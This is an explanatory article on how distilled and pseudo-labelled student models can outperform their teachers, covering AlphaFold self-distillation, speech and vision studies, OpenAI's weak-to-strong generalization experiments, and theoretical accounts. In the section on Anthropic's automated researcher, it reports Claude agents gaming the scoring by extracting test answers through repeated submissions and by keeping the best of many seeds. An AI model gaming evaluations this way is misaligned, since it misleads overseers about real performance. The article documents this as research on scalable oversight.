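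Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank. They used it to predict the shapes of 355,993 other proteins and kept the high-confidence predictions. Then they trained the same design again from scratch, with predicted structures as three-quarters of the training examples and experimental ones as the rest.

The noise here is in the input. AlphaFold 2 receives a protein's sequence and an alignment, which is a list of similar sequences from related proteins. Differences among these sequences give clues to the protein's shape. The first network made its predictions from full alignments, and the second had to reproduce them from randomly thinned alignments and fragments of the protein. This corresponds to a teacher seeing a clean photograph and a student seeing a distorted one.

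Jumper and colleagues tested the method by training versions of the system with individual components removed and comparing them with the average of three complete versions. They compared the versions on 87 protein domains from CASP14, a blind prediction contest held in 2020, and on 2,261 other protein chains. They report that self-distillation considerably improves accuracy, though they show the size of the improvement only as a point on a chart. They also say that the design reaches high accuracy when trained on experimental data alone, so the method improved a system that already worked well. Teacher and student have the same design, as with born-again networks, but this student is also trained on hundreds of thousands of proteins that the teacher was not.

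An independent replication found no further gain. *OpenProteinSet* trained OpenFold, an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold 2, on experimental structures and about 270,000 structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 itself. On 90 domains from the next contest, CASP15, OpenFold scored 73.8 out of 100 on average and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The teacher was the finished AlphaFold 2, which had already benefited from self-distillation, so OpenFold had less to gain than the student in AlphaFold 2's own training did.

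### Vision and speech systems from 2026

Recent systems trained on pseudo-labels still sometimes surpass the models that produced the labels. One example comes from point tracking, the task of following a single point, such as the tip of a dog's ear, through a video. In *Real-World Point Tracking with Verifier-Guided Pseudo-Labeling*, Aydemir, Güney and Xie (2026) used six existing trackers to label about 5,000 real videos. A verifier network, trained on synthetic videos where the true positions are known, chose the most reliable tracker for each frame.

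The student started as a copy of one of the six trackers and outperformed all of them on all four test sets. On long videos filmed from a person's own viewpoint, it located 67.3% of points accurately (averaged over several tolerances), compared with 62.0% for its best teacher. The verifier can also combine trackers directly, without training a student. On the two test sets where Aydemir and colleagues give figures for a combination of five trackers, the combination scored 81.1% and 83.1%, slightly above the student's 80.3% and 82.6%. As with Hinton and colleagues' speech recognisers, the student surpassed each teacher but not the teachers combined.

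*Adapt, Label, Distill* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained small, fast networks to find objects in images, using human labels for only about 5% of the training images. The main teacher was SAM 3, a large vision model first adapted to each task with the same 5%. The table shows average precision for three of the six tasks, which measures from 0 to 100 how reliably and exactly a network finds objects. The last column is the strong ceiling.

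| Task | Teacher | Student's design, 5% of labels only | Student | Student's design, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial images (Fruitjes) | 64.0 | 60.4 | 68.1 | 69.9 |
| X-rays | 67.5 | 73.0 | 69.8 | 77.1 |
| Household waste | 58.8 | 30.8 | 51.6 | 54.1 |

On the industrial images, the student beat both its teacher and its baseline and came close to the ceiling. On X-rays, it beat the teacher but would have scored higher without one. On household waste, it scored 7 points below the teacher, although the teacher's labels improved its score by 21 points.

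Yang and colleagues also compared three teachers for the same small student on the waste images. The weakest teacher, a larger network from the student's family, scored 35.1 and its student scored 39.2. The strongest, SAM 3, scored 58.8 and its student scored 48.0. Only the student of the weakest teacher surpassed its teacher, and it scored the lowest of the three students.

In speech recognition, how the student uses the pseudo-labels can determine whether it surpasses the teacher. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (*Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, 2026) started with a recogniser that was trained on audiobooks and got 66.4% of words wrong on recorded phone calls to banks. They transcribed 54 hours of such calls with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and trained the student on the transcripts in two ways.

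Ordinary training teaches the student to copy Whisper's transcripts word for word. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead has the student write four transcripts of each recording, scores each by how closely it matches Whisper's, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a caller asks for "a loan" and Whisper writes "alone", four attempts that all contain "a loan" lose the same number of points, and subtracting the average cancels the loss. The error does harm only if one of the attempts repeats it.

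| Source of the transcripts | Errors in the transcripts | Student that copied | Student trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.4% | 32.1% | 14.1% |
| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.6% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3 ASR | 11.1% | 13.8% | 11.4% |

The students that copied the transcripts did worse than the transcripts themselves and reproduced nearly all the wrong words in them. The students trained with GRPO did far better than a weak teacher and about as well as the best one. When trained on correct human transcripts, the same student design reached error rates of 9.5% to 10.8%, depending on the method. Kumar and colleagues measured the transcripts' errors on the training calls and the students' errors on separate test calls, so small differences between the columns mean little. The gap for Whisper Tiny is probably too large to be explained this way.

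GRPO works only if the student can already produce the right words some of the time. Kumar and colleagues could not use it directly for Hindi, Hebrew, Vietnamese or Serbian, because a student that had learned only English wrote every attempt as English-like sounds in the Latin alphabet. They first had to train it to copy the transcripts.

In other studies the student only matched its teacher or did worse. In *StreamHear* (2026), the student transcribes speech as it arrives, while its teacher hears the whole recording first. At best, the student got 9.56% of words wrong, against the teacher's 9.55%. Students in *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT* (2026) learned to identify English accents from pseudo-labels and scored about 3 points below their teachers on recordings of non-native speakers. One teacher could recognise only six accents, so it gave British and Singaporean speakers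 one of six wrong labels, and pseudo-labelling did not help even with a strict confidence threshold of 95%. *Decoupled Pipeline with Proposal Reranking and Score Fusion* (2026) trained students on the output of its detector, which finds marine animals in images, but left them out of the final system. The first student found more animals than before but drew less precise boxes around them, and the paper concluded that the pseudo-labels were reinforcing the teacher's errors.

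## Strong students trained by weak teachers

Noisy Student networks were only moderately larger than their teachers, and they trained on both correct labels and their teachers' labels. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained large language models using labels only from far smaller ones. The large models outscored their teachers in almost every combination the team tried.

The experiment simulated a future problem. Developers steer language models by having people rate the models' answers and reinforcing the answers people prefer, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may be unable to judge it. Burns and colleagues had no such model to study, so they used a small model in place of the human raters and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

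### The design

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, meaning that they shared GPT-4's general design and training text but differed in size. The largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. When Burns and colleagues speak of a "GPT-2-level" teacher, they mean a small member of this family, not OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 itself. For each task they followed three steps:

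1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model (trained it further on one task) using the correct labels for half of a dataset. This model, the weak teacher, then labelled the other half.
2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on the teacher's labels. This was the strong student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to get the strong ceiling.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that other researchers have since adopted the same steps. If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5.

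PGR becomes unstable when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. With a teacher at 88 and a ceiling of 90, a one-point change in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. PGR also does not account for what the large model could do before it was trained on the teacher's labels. If the large model in the first example already scores 72 with a well-written prompt, it has a PGR of 0.4 without a teacher, and the labels contribute only 3 of the 15 points by which the student beats its teacher.

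### Results on three kinds of task

For the first kind of task, Burns and colleagues converted 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets, into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to name the best move. The third was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. OpenAI used a reward model to train ChatGPT. The table gives the results of naive training, in which the student learns to match the teacher's labels.

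| Task | PGR with naive training | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even for the widest gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays low |

In "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (Burns et al., 2023), GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language datasets. On chess, larger students of the same teacher closed less of the gap, so the researchers also tried training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before.

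Reward modelling is the task closest to the one that motivated the study, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.1 to 0.2 by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without using people's preferences between replies. This gain came even though the ceiling model had the same preparation. The text included replies written by people and stronger models, so some of the improvement may come from the student seeing better examples.

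### Copying the teacher's mistakes

The students trained for only one to five passes through limited data, so they never copied their teachers perfectly, though they came closer to doing so as they trained. In reward modelling with a large gap between teacher and student, the student's accuracy rose and then began to fall well before the end of the first pass.

To measure how much this lowered performance, Burns and colleagues stopped training when the student scored highest against the correct answers. Doing so raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language datasets, but it isn't a usable method because it requires the correct answers.

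In many cases, naively trained students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which also showed that the students copied mistakes. If a teacher gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and the student gives the same answer as the teacher on 80%, the student must be repeating a wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions.

Larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is surprising, because a larger network can fit more complicated patterns and so should learn a small model's mistakes more easily. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when they have little data to learn from. Stanton and colleagues had reported a similar result for born-again networks, which failed to match their teachers despite having the capacity to do so.

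Burns and colleagues tested how much the difficulty of predicting a teacher's errors matters. They trained simple classifiers on a medium-sized model's internal representation of a set of science questions, giving the teachers part of the representation and the students all of it. A student could therefore in principle reproduce everything its teacher did, including its errors, and these students hardly improved on their teachers. The researchers then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random, which made the errors impossible to predict. Students trained on those labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves.

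Suppose 100 similar questions all have the answer "yes". If the teacher labels a random 30 of them "no", the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is still to answer "yes" every time, and a student that learns this rule gets all 100 right. If the teacher instead labels the 30 longest questions "no", a student can fit the labels perfectly by learning to answer "no" to long questions, and it then gets the same 30 wrong as the teacher.

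In a harsher version of the test, each prompt ended by stating whether the teacher thought the answer was correct and asking what the student thought, so the student could simply copy the teacher. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

The students' lead over their teachers therefore depends on the teachers' errors being hard to predict. A human teacher's errors might not be, because language models learn from so much human writing. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that a future model could be very good at predicting what its human raters will say, including their mistakes.

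### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues' main remedy was an extra term in the loss that rewards the student for trusting its own answers. For a yes-or-no question, let f be the probability that the student gives to "yes", and w the probability that the teacher gives to it. Let h be the student's answer rounded to 1 or 0, depending on whether f is above a threshold. The loss is

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

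where CE is cross-entropy and α sets how much weight the student's own answer gets. This is the same as ordinary training towards a blended target, (1 − α) × w + α × h.

Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 80% and the teacher gives it 30%. In naive training the target is 30%, so the student moves a long way towards the teacher's "no". With a weight of α = 0.75 on the student's own answer, counted as 100% "yes", the target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100% = 82.5%, and the student becomes slightly surer of "yes". With α = 0.5, the target is 65%, so the student becomes less sure but doesn't change its answer.

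The method is self-training in which the student's current answers serve as hard pseudo-labels, so the loss also reinforces poor answers. Burns and colleagues raise α, the weight on the student's own answers, from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so the teacher's labels have the most influence at the beginning. They also adjust the threshold so that exactly half of the answers in each batch count as "yes". This relies on knowing that the datasets contain equal numbers of each answer, which they had ensured by balancing them, and it is practical only for questions with few possible answers.

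For the smallest teacher and the largest student, the loss raised median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. The students also repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes and lost less accuracy when trained for too long. In a few cases the student matched the correct answers better than the labels it had trained on.

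The loss did slightly worse than naive training for smaller students. It also did not fix the poor results in the experiment that put the teacher's answer in the prompt, where average PGR was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original questions.

### A replication with open models

OpenAI's models are private, so outsiders could not rerun these experiments exactly. In 2024, EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, published a reproduction by Scherlis and others. The teacher was a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. The researchers used 25 datasets, made up of OpenAI's 22 language datasets (one in two versions) and two others. All the models were nearly perfect on four of them, and the student beat its teacher on the other 21.

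The confidence loss did less well. It beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This is consistent with OpenAI's own results, in which the loss made little difference when the teacher and student differed in size by roughly this much.

The EleutherAI team tried several other changes, with mostly negative results. Relabeling the data with the student and training a fresh copy on the new labels didn't consistently help. Removing the 10% of examples whose labels looked most suspicious, based on the student's internal activations, gave worse results than keeping them.

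Naive training on the teacher's labels may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. The teacher's rules of thumb produced the labels, so the labels are better evidence for those rules than for the true answers. Training may still work because pretraining has given the student such a strong leaning towards the true answers that a limited number of labels can't overcome it.

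### Drawing out abilities or adding new ones

Burns and colleagues attribute the students' lead to elicitation. A model that can write complicated code should already be able to recognise whether code does what the user wanted, so the labels only have to indicate that this is the task. If so, a student's lead over its teacher reflects ability the student already had rather than growth in ability.

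Their prompting experiments support this. On seven of the language tasks, they prompted models with a written instruction, sometimes with five solved examples, instead of fine-tuning them. Small models did badly, but with five correctly labelled examples, the largest were competitive on many tasks with models fine-tuned on correct labels. When the examples had the weak teacher's labels, the largest models did about as well as students naively fine-tuned on weak labels, or better. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than both.

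The chess results show more clearly that comparing a student only with its teacher can be misleading. The models had seen many chess games during pretraining, and the large ones were already fairly good at the puzzles without further training. Some students of very weak teachers did worse than the same model without further training, even when they matched or beat their teachers.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) shows how much of a student's lead over its teacher can exist before training begins. The researchers used a pretrained Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to label multiple-choice questions for larger Qwen3 models. The teacher had no fine-tuning on the task and scored 52.6%. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

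| Student's parameters | Before training | Trained on the teacher's labels | Trained on selected labels | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 52.6 | 59.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 69.1 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| 4 billion | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| 8 billion | 77.3 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| 14 billion | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Every student larger than the teacher beat it by at least 16 points before training on any labels. Their performance gap recovered (PGR) would already have been between 69% and 78% at that point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid counting this existing advantage by measuring recovery from the untrained student's score instead of the teacher's.

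Training on the teacher's labels then added 4.9 to 6.6 points at every student size. The smallest student, which is the same model as the teacher, gained 6.6 points from its own labels. That gain is hard to explain as a transfer of knowledge, since the model produced the labels itself. More likely, the labels got the students used to the question format or helped them use their existing abilities more consistently.

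The "selected labels" column gives the results for students trained after a filter removed the teacher's less reliable answers. The filter, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues call a trust function, is a small network that uses the teacher's internal activations to estimate whether the teacher's answer is right. They trained it on correctly labelled questions from a different benchmark. Across eight pairs of teacher and student, including three from another family of models, the students were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on correct labels in five cases, better in one and worse in two. Burns and colleagues had earlier kept only the labels on which the teacher was most confident, which helped only when the labels were very bad, with about 60% of them right.

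Weak labels can still improve a student substantially. The teacher scored 4.3% on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. A student with 4 billion parameters improved from 10.9% to 19.6% after training on the teacher's answers to other problems, and to 22.0% with the filter. Correct answers would have raised its score to 22.9%. The training method was GRPO, which, as in Kumar and colleagues' speech experiments, can only reinforce solutions the student already finds some of the time.

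An experiment with images addresses the objection that language models' pretraining data included most of the test questions, or similar ones. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label ImageNet photographs for newer networks that had been pretrained on images without category labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. A classifier trained on AlexNet's labels, using the features of the best newer network, was right 64.2% of the time, and one trained on correct labels was right 74.9% of the time. The PGR was therefore 41.5%. During pretraining, the newer network had already learned to represent photographs in a way that made the categories easy to separate.

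*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that weak-to-strong generalization requires pretraining. It proves this in a simplified mathematical model that treats pretraining as a standard statistical method for finding the main patterns in data. It also tests hundreds of training checkpoints of language models, but mostly on judging whether answers are harmless and helpful, so the claim is less secure for mathematics or code.

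There is also evidence that the teacher contributes something of its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) paired four small teachers (1 to 3 billion parameters) with three larger students (7 to 9 billion) and trained each pair on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. Before training, they measured how similar each student's answers were to its teacher's, counting only agreement beyond chance. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they instead agree on 91% of yes-or-no questions, they score 0.5, halfway from chance to complete agreement. The full version of the measure uses the models' probabilities as well as their top answers.

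Students gained more when they were less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Differences in accuracy explain part of this, because a student that starts far behind its teacher will often give different answers and has a lot of room to improve. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation shrank to −0.35, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about an eighth of the remaining variation. They point out that a correlation doesn't establish that dissimilarity causes the gain.

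Their averages over all 180 runs were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher, fine-tuned on correct labels | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |
| Ceiling if the student also used all of the teacher's knowledge | 89.2% |

Unlike the Qwen3 teacher, these teachers started ahead of their students. To find the source of the students' gains, Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by whether the teacher and the strong ceiling model got them right. The trained students scored 71.9% on questions that only the ceiling model got right and 42.2% on those that only the teacher got right. Goel and colleagues attribute the first result to elicitation and the second to complementary knowledge, meaning things the teacher had learned that fine-tuning on correct labels didn't bring out in the student.

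The 89.2% ceiling appears to count every question that either the ceiling model or the teacher gets right. If so, the ceiling model alone is right on about 10% of questions, and the teacher alone on about 3%. Elicitation would then account for roughly 7 points of the students' accuracy, and complementary knowledge for roughly 1.

Even that one point may be too high. Two copies of the same model, fine-tuned on the same correct labels with different random seeds, would also disagree on some questions, and the second would correctly answer some that the first got wrong, without any help from a teacher. Goel and colleagues' test needs this control to show that the 42.2% came from the teacher. Their evidence makes it plausible that a weak teacher can pass on something new, but most of the gain in their experiment came from ability the student already had.

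They also found that, among 130 language models, the more capable ones make more similar mistakes. If students gain more from dissimilar teachers, this gain should shrink as models get better.

### Methods found by Claude agents

The highest reported PGR comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026), in which AI agents did the research. The teacher was a Qwen1.5 chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a pretrained Qwen3 model with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

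Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, which fits OpenAI's low results on reward modelling. The researchers then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace and a vague suggestion of where to start, and all of them shared a forum for results. In five days and 800 combined hours of work, costing about $18,000, the agents found a method with a PGR of 0.97.

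The agents' best methods relied heavily on the student's own judgement. One, with a PGR of 0.78, asked the untrained student which of two replies was better, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the replies. It then combined this starting estimate with the teacher's label, which it treated as fallible evidence.

For example, suppose that the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. On questions like this one, the method estimates that the teacher picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

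(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 73%

The student trains on a label that favours A, the opposite of the teacher's label. The improved student then makes new estimates, and the process repeats.

Another method reached a PGR of 0.93. It searched the student's internal activations for a signal of which reply was better, and gave more weight to examples where this signal agreed with the teacher. It then adjusted the student until swapping the order of the replies no longer changed its preference, and averaged 16 separately trained students. Averaging tends to raise accuracy by itself, so some of the 0.93 may not come from making better use of the teacher.

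The 0.97 is also probably an overestimate of what the best method would achieve on fresh data. The agents could submit predictions without limit and see the PGR each time, so they were in effect training on the test set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe how agents exploited it. Some trained many students from different random seeds and kept whichever scored best. Others worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified cheating entries, but picking the best of many honest attempts also inflates a score.

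Results on new tasks are therefore more informative. Wen and colleagues applied the two best methods to mathematics and programming, where the model has to judge whether a solution is correct. They allowed changes only to the methods' settings.

| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | – | 0.75 | Worse than no method |

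The best method still did about twice as well on programming as the methods tuned by people. The second method relied on the student's predictions before any training, which were much weaker for programming than for mathematics, so it had little ability to draw out.

The last test applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, in Anthropic's own training system. The method improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. But according to Wen and colleagues' full write-up, it was the method with a PGR of 0.78, which wasn't the best, so the test doesn't show whether the best one would have worked.

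Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step, in which the method asks the untrained model for its preference. On the commercial data, the model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they asked in the wrong way, because they had the model answer with a single letter without reasoning first.

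## What theory proves about students that surpass their teachers

A strong student of a weak teacher can use what it learned in pretraining, but a born-again network starts from random parameters and trains on the same data as its teacher. It still often scores higher than the teacher. The teacher's outputs depend only on its training data and some random numbers, so they can't contain any fact about the world that the data lacked. For this reason, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) call the improvement a mystery in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*.

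The objection correctly implies that a student with no other source of information can't, on average, beat the best possible use of the teacher's data. But finite training rarely makes the best possible use of data, so the student can still improve on the teacher. The average of ten noisy readings of a room's temperature is usually closer to the truth than a single reading, although calculating it adds no measurement. In the same way, a second round of training can extract information that the first round missed.

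Students with extra unlabelled examples, correct labels or pretraining do have other sources of information, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

### Averaging out errors

Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. If it answers each question three times, all three answers are right with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority answer is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five answers, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with enough answers it is almost always right.

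Voting does not remove systematic errors. If the teacher always gives the same wrong answer to 30% of the questions, its accuracy stays at 70% however many votes are taken. Real teachers probably make both random and systematic errors. A teacher that is always wrong on 20% of the questions and right 87.5% of the time on the others also averages 70%. Three votes raise its accuracy to 76.6% and five raise it to 78.7%, but no number of votes can raise it above 80%.

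A student can do this averaging without asking the teacher the same question repeatedly, as Burns and colleagues' experiment with randomly flipped labels showed. Cross-entropy training pushes the student to match how often the teacher gives each answer to similar questions. If the student samples its answers from these probabilities, it does no better than the teacher, so it gains only by always giving its most probable answer.

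Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a general version of this. In their setup, one of several teachers, chosen at random, labels each training example, and the student learns perfectly from these labels. If the student samples from the probabilities it has learned, its expected score is the average of the teachers' scores, so it can't beat the best teacher. It can beat the best teacher only at a low temperature, where it nearly always chooses the most probable answer.

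The teachers may also have different strengths. For example, one chess player might always find the good move in openings but move at random in endgames, while another does the reverse. If every position has ten legal moves and only one is good, each player finds the good move 55% of the time on a test that is half openings and half endgames. A student trained on both gives the good move a probability of 55% in every position and each of the others 5%. It also scores 55% if it samples, but it scores 100% if it always plays the most probable move.

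Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on real chess games, with human players as the teachers. They trained networks with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a public chess website, between players rated below a set maximum. The training data included the moves and result of each game but not the players' ratings, the rules of chess, or a picture of the board. The researchers then measured the networks' strength in 300 games each against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

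At a temperature near zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by only 2.2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes, so choosing the most common move avoids most of them.

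They attribute the failure of the 1500 network to stronger players' moves varying less, in positions common enough to measure, which left the network fewer random errors to remove. This is plausible, but the networks trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached about the same rating despite their different data. A network of this size that plays without seeing the board may simply be unable to get far beyond 1500 by imitating people.

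The theory assumes unlimited data and test questions like those in training. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could have devised. If the teacher is a model, its developers can take the majority vote directly by asking it several times, so a fair test would compare the student with the teacher's majority answer.

### The misfit theorem

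Random errors can cancel, but a student may also escape some of its teacher's systematic errors because it can't reproduce them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that, under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

The disagreement, which they call the misfit, measures how badly the student fits the teacher's labels. The theorem has four assumptions:

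- The predictions are numbers, such as a molecule's solubility, and every quantity in the formula is an average squared difference (squared loss).
- The set of functions the student can learn is convex. If it contains two functions, it also contains every weighted average of them. This is true when training adjusts only the last layer of a network and leaves the rest fixed.
- The set contains the truth.
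- The student finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's, measured over all possible examples and not just a sample.

The teacher can be any function at all.

Suppose there are only two examples and the correct value for both is 0, so the truth is the point (0, 0) on a graph. A teacher that predicts 3 and 4 is at (3, 4), and its squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. Suppose the student can predict any number for the first example but only 0 for the second, so its possible positions form the horizontal axis. The point on that axis closest to the teacher is (3, 0), where the student copies the teacher's error on the first example but not on the second. The student's squared error is 9, and its squared disagreement with the teacher is 16, which is the difference between 25 and 9. The theorem uses averages instead of sums, which halves all three numbers.

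The proof uses the same picture, in which the truth, the teacher and the student form a triangle. If the angle at the student were less than 90 degrees, the student could get closer to the teacher by moving a little towards the truth. Convexity guarantees that the points along that line are available to the student, so it wouldn't have been at the closest point to the teacher. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

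The student's improvement over the teacher can be larger than the disagreement between them. If the student can only reach the part of the axis between (0, 0) and (2, 0), it ends up at (2, 0) with an error of 4, although the formula guarantees only that the error is at most 25 − 17 = 8.

The guarantee fails without convexity. A student that could choose only between (0, 0) and (4, 6) would pick (4, 6) because it is closer to the teacher, and its error would be 52.

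Whether the student can represent the truth also matters. If the truth is (0, 3), the student does worse than the teacher, with an error of 18 compared with 10, even though they still disagree by 16. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues covers cases where the truth is slightly outside the set and the student sees a limited sample. It adds error terms that shrink as the student's representation improves and the sample grows.

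They tested the formula on three collections of molecules, predicting properties such as solubility. The student was a 12-layer network already trained extensively on molecular data, and the teachers were much smaller networks with brief training. The student's gain closely followed its disagreement with the teacher. On one collection, though, the student's error was higher than the theorem's upper limit for all eight teachers, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2. This doesn't contradict the exact theorem, which assumes perfect conditions, but it shows that the extra terms are not negligible.

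In simulations, Charikar and colleagues also had the better network teach the worse one. The disagreement between student and teacher then matched the accuracy the student lost. Disagreement therefore indicates improvement only if there is independent reason to think that the student has the better representation. A larger network doesn't always have one, because when they pretrained both networks on little data, the smaller one learned the better representation.

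The theorem does not cover classification, so it doesn't directly apply to most of the experiments on weak teachers.

### Self-distillation as smoothing

To explain the gains from self-distillation, Mobahi and colleagues study models that fit noisy points with the smoothest curve whose average squared error is below a set tolerance. Each round of self-distillation fits a new model to the previous model's predictions at the same points.

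Such a curve is a weighted sum of basic patterns, some broad and some fine. Each fit multiplies the weight of a pattern by

d / (c + d)

where d is larger for the patterns that the model favours, usually the broad ones, and c is a positive number that depends on the tolerance. In the table, c is always 1, though in the actual method it changes from round to round. The percentages give the share of each pattern in the original labels that remains.

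| Pattern | d | First model | After one round of self-distillation | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 9 | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| Medium | 1 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Fine | 1/9 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Every pattern shrinks, but the fine ones shrink much faster, so later models use fewer patterns. This is a form of regularization, which helps if the fine patterns are mostly noise and hurts if they are real.

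Too many rounds of self-distillation always do harm. The predictions shrink each round until a flat line at zero fits them within the allowed error. A flat line is the smoothest possible curve, so training produces it in that round and every later one. In an example with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the fit improved, then became too smooth, and collapsed after the third round.

To check whether neural networks behave similarly, Mobahi and colleagues ran more than ten consecutive rounds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the original training labels fell with each round, while test accuracy rose and then fell. Earlier studies had usually stopped after one or two rounds, before test accuracy began to fall.

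Mobahi and colleagues also prove that a model produced by any number of rounds is identical to one fitted once to the original labels with a different smoothness penalty. This resolves the information objection for their setting, because the student learns nothing that the data didn't contain, and its teacher could have matched it with a better-chosen penalty. Stopping the first model's training earlier would not have the same effect, because it does not remove fine patterns in the same way. Networks stopped at the same training loss as the self-distilled ones had different test accuracy.

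The proofs cover curve fitting with squared loss, which matches the behaviour of neural networks only when they are extremely wide. Nagarajan and colleagues later proved a similar result for linear models trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train real networks. By time t, such a model has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of each pattern, where λ is the pattern's strength. A student learns a share of what its teacher learned, so the two shares multiply, which shrinks weak patterns proportionally more than strong ones. If teacher and student have learned a strong pattern equally well, the student has learned the weaker ones less.

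In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) study linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. They prove that, compared with a single round, several rounds of self-distillation can reduce the excess risk (the error above the lowest achievable level) by a factor as large as the number of inputs. On real datasets, the mean squared error fell by up to 47%. Both figures are best cases, so they don't conflict with the eventual decline that Mobahi and colleagues found.

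### Learning features that the teacher missed

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, offer a different explanation. They assume the data has a "multi-view" structure, in which several features can each identify a category. A BMW might be recognisable by its grille or its wheels. Most photographs show both, but some show only one.

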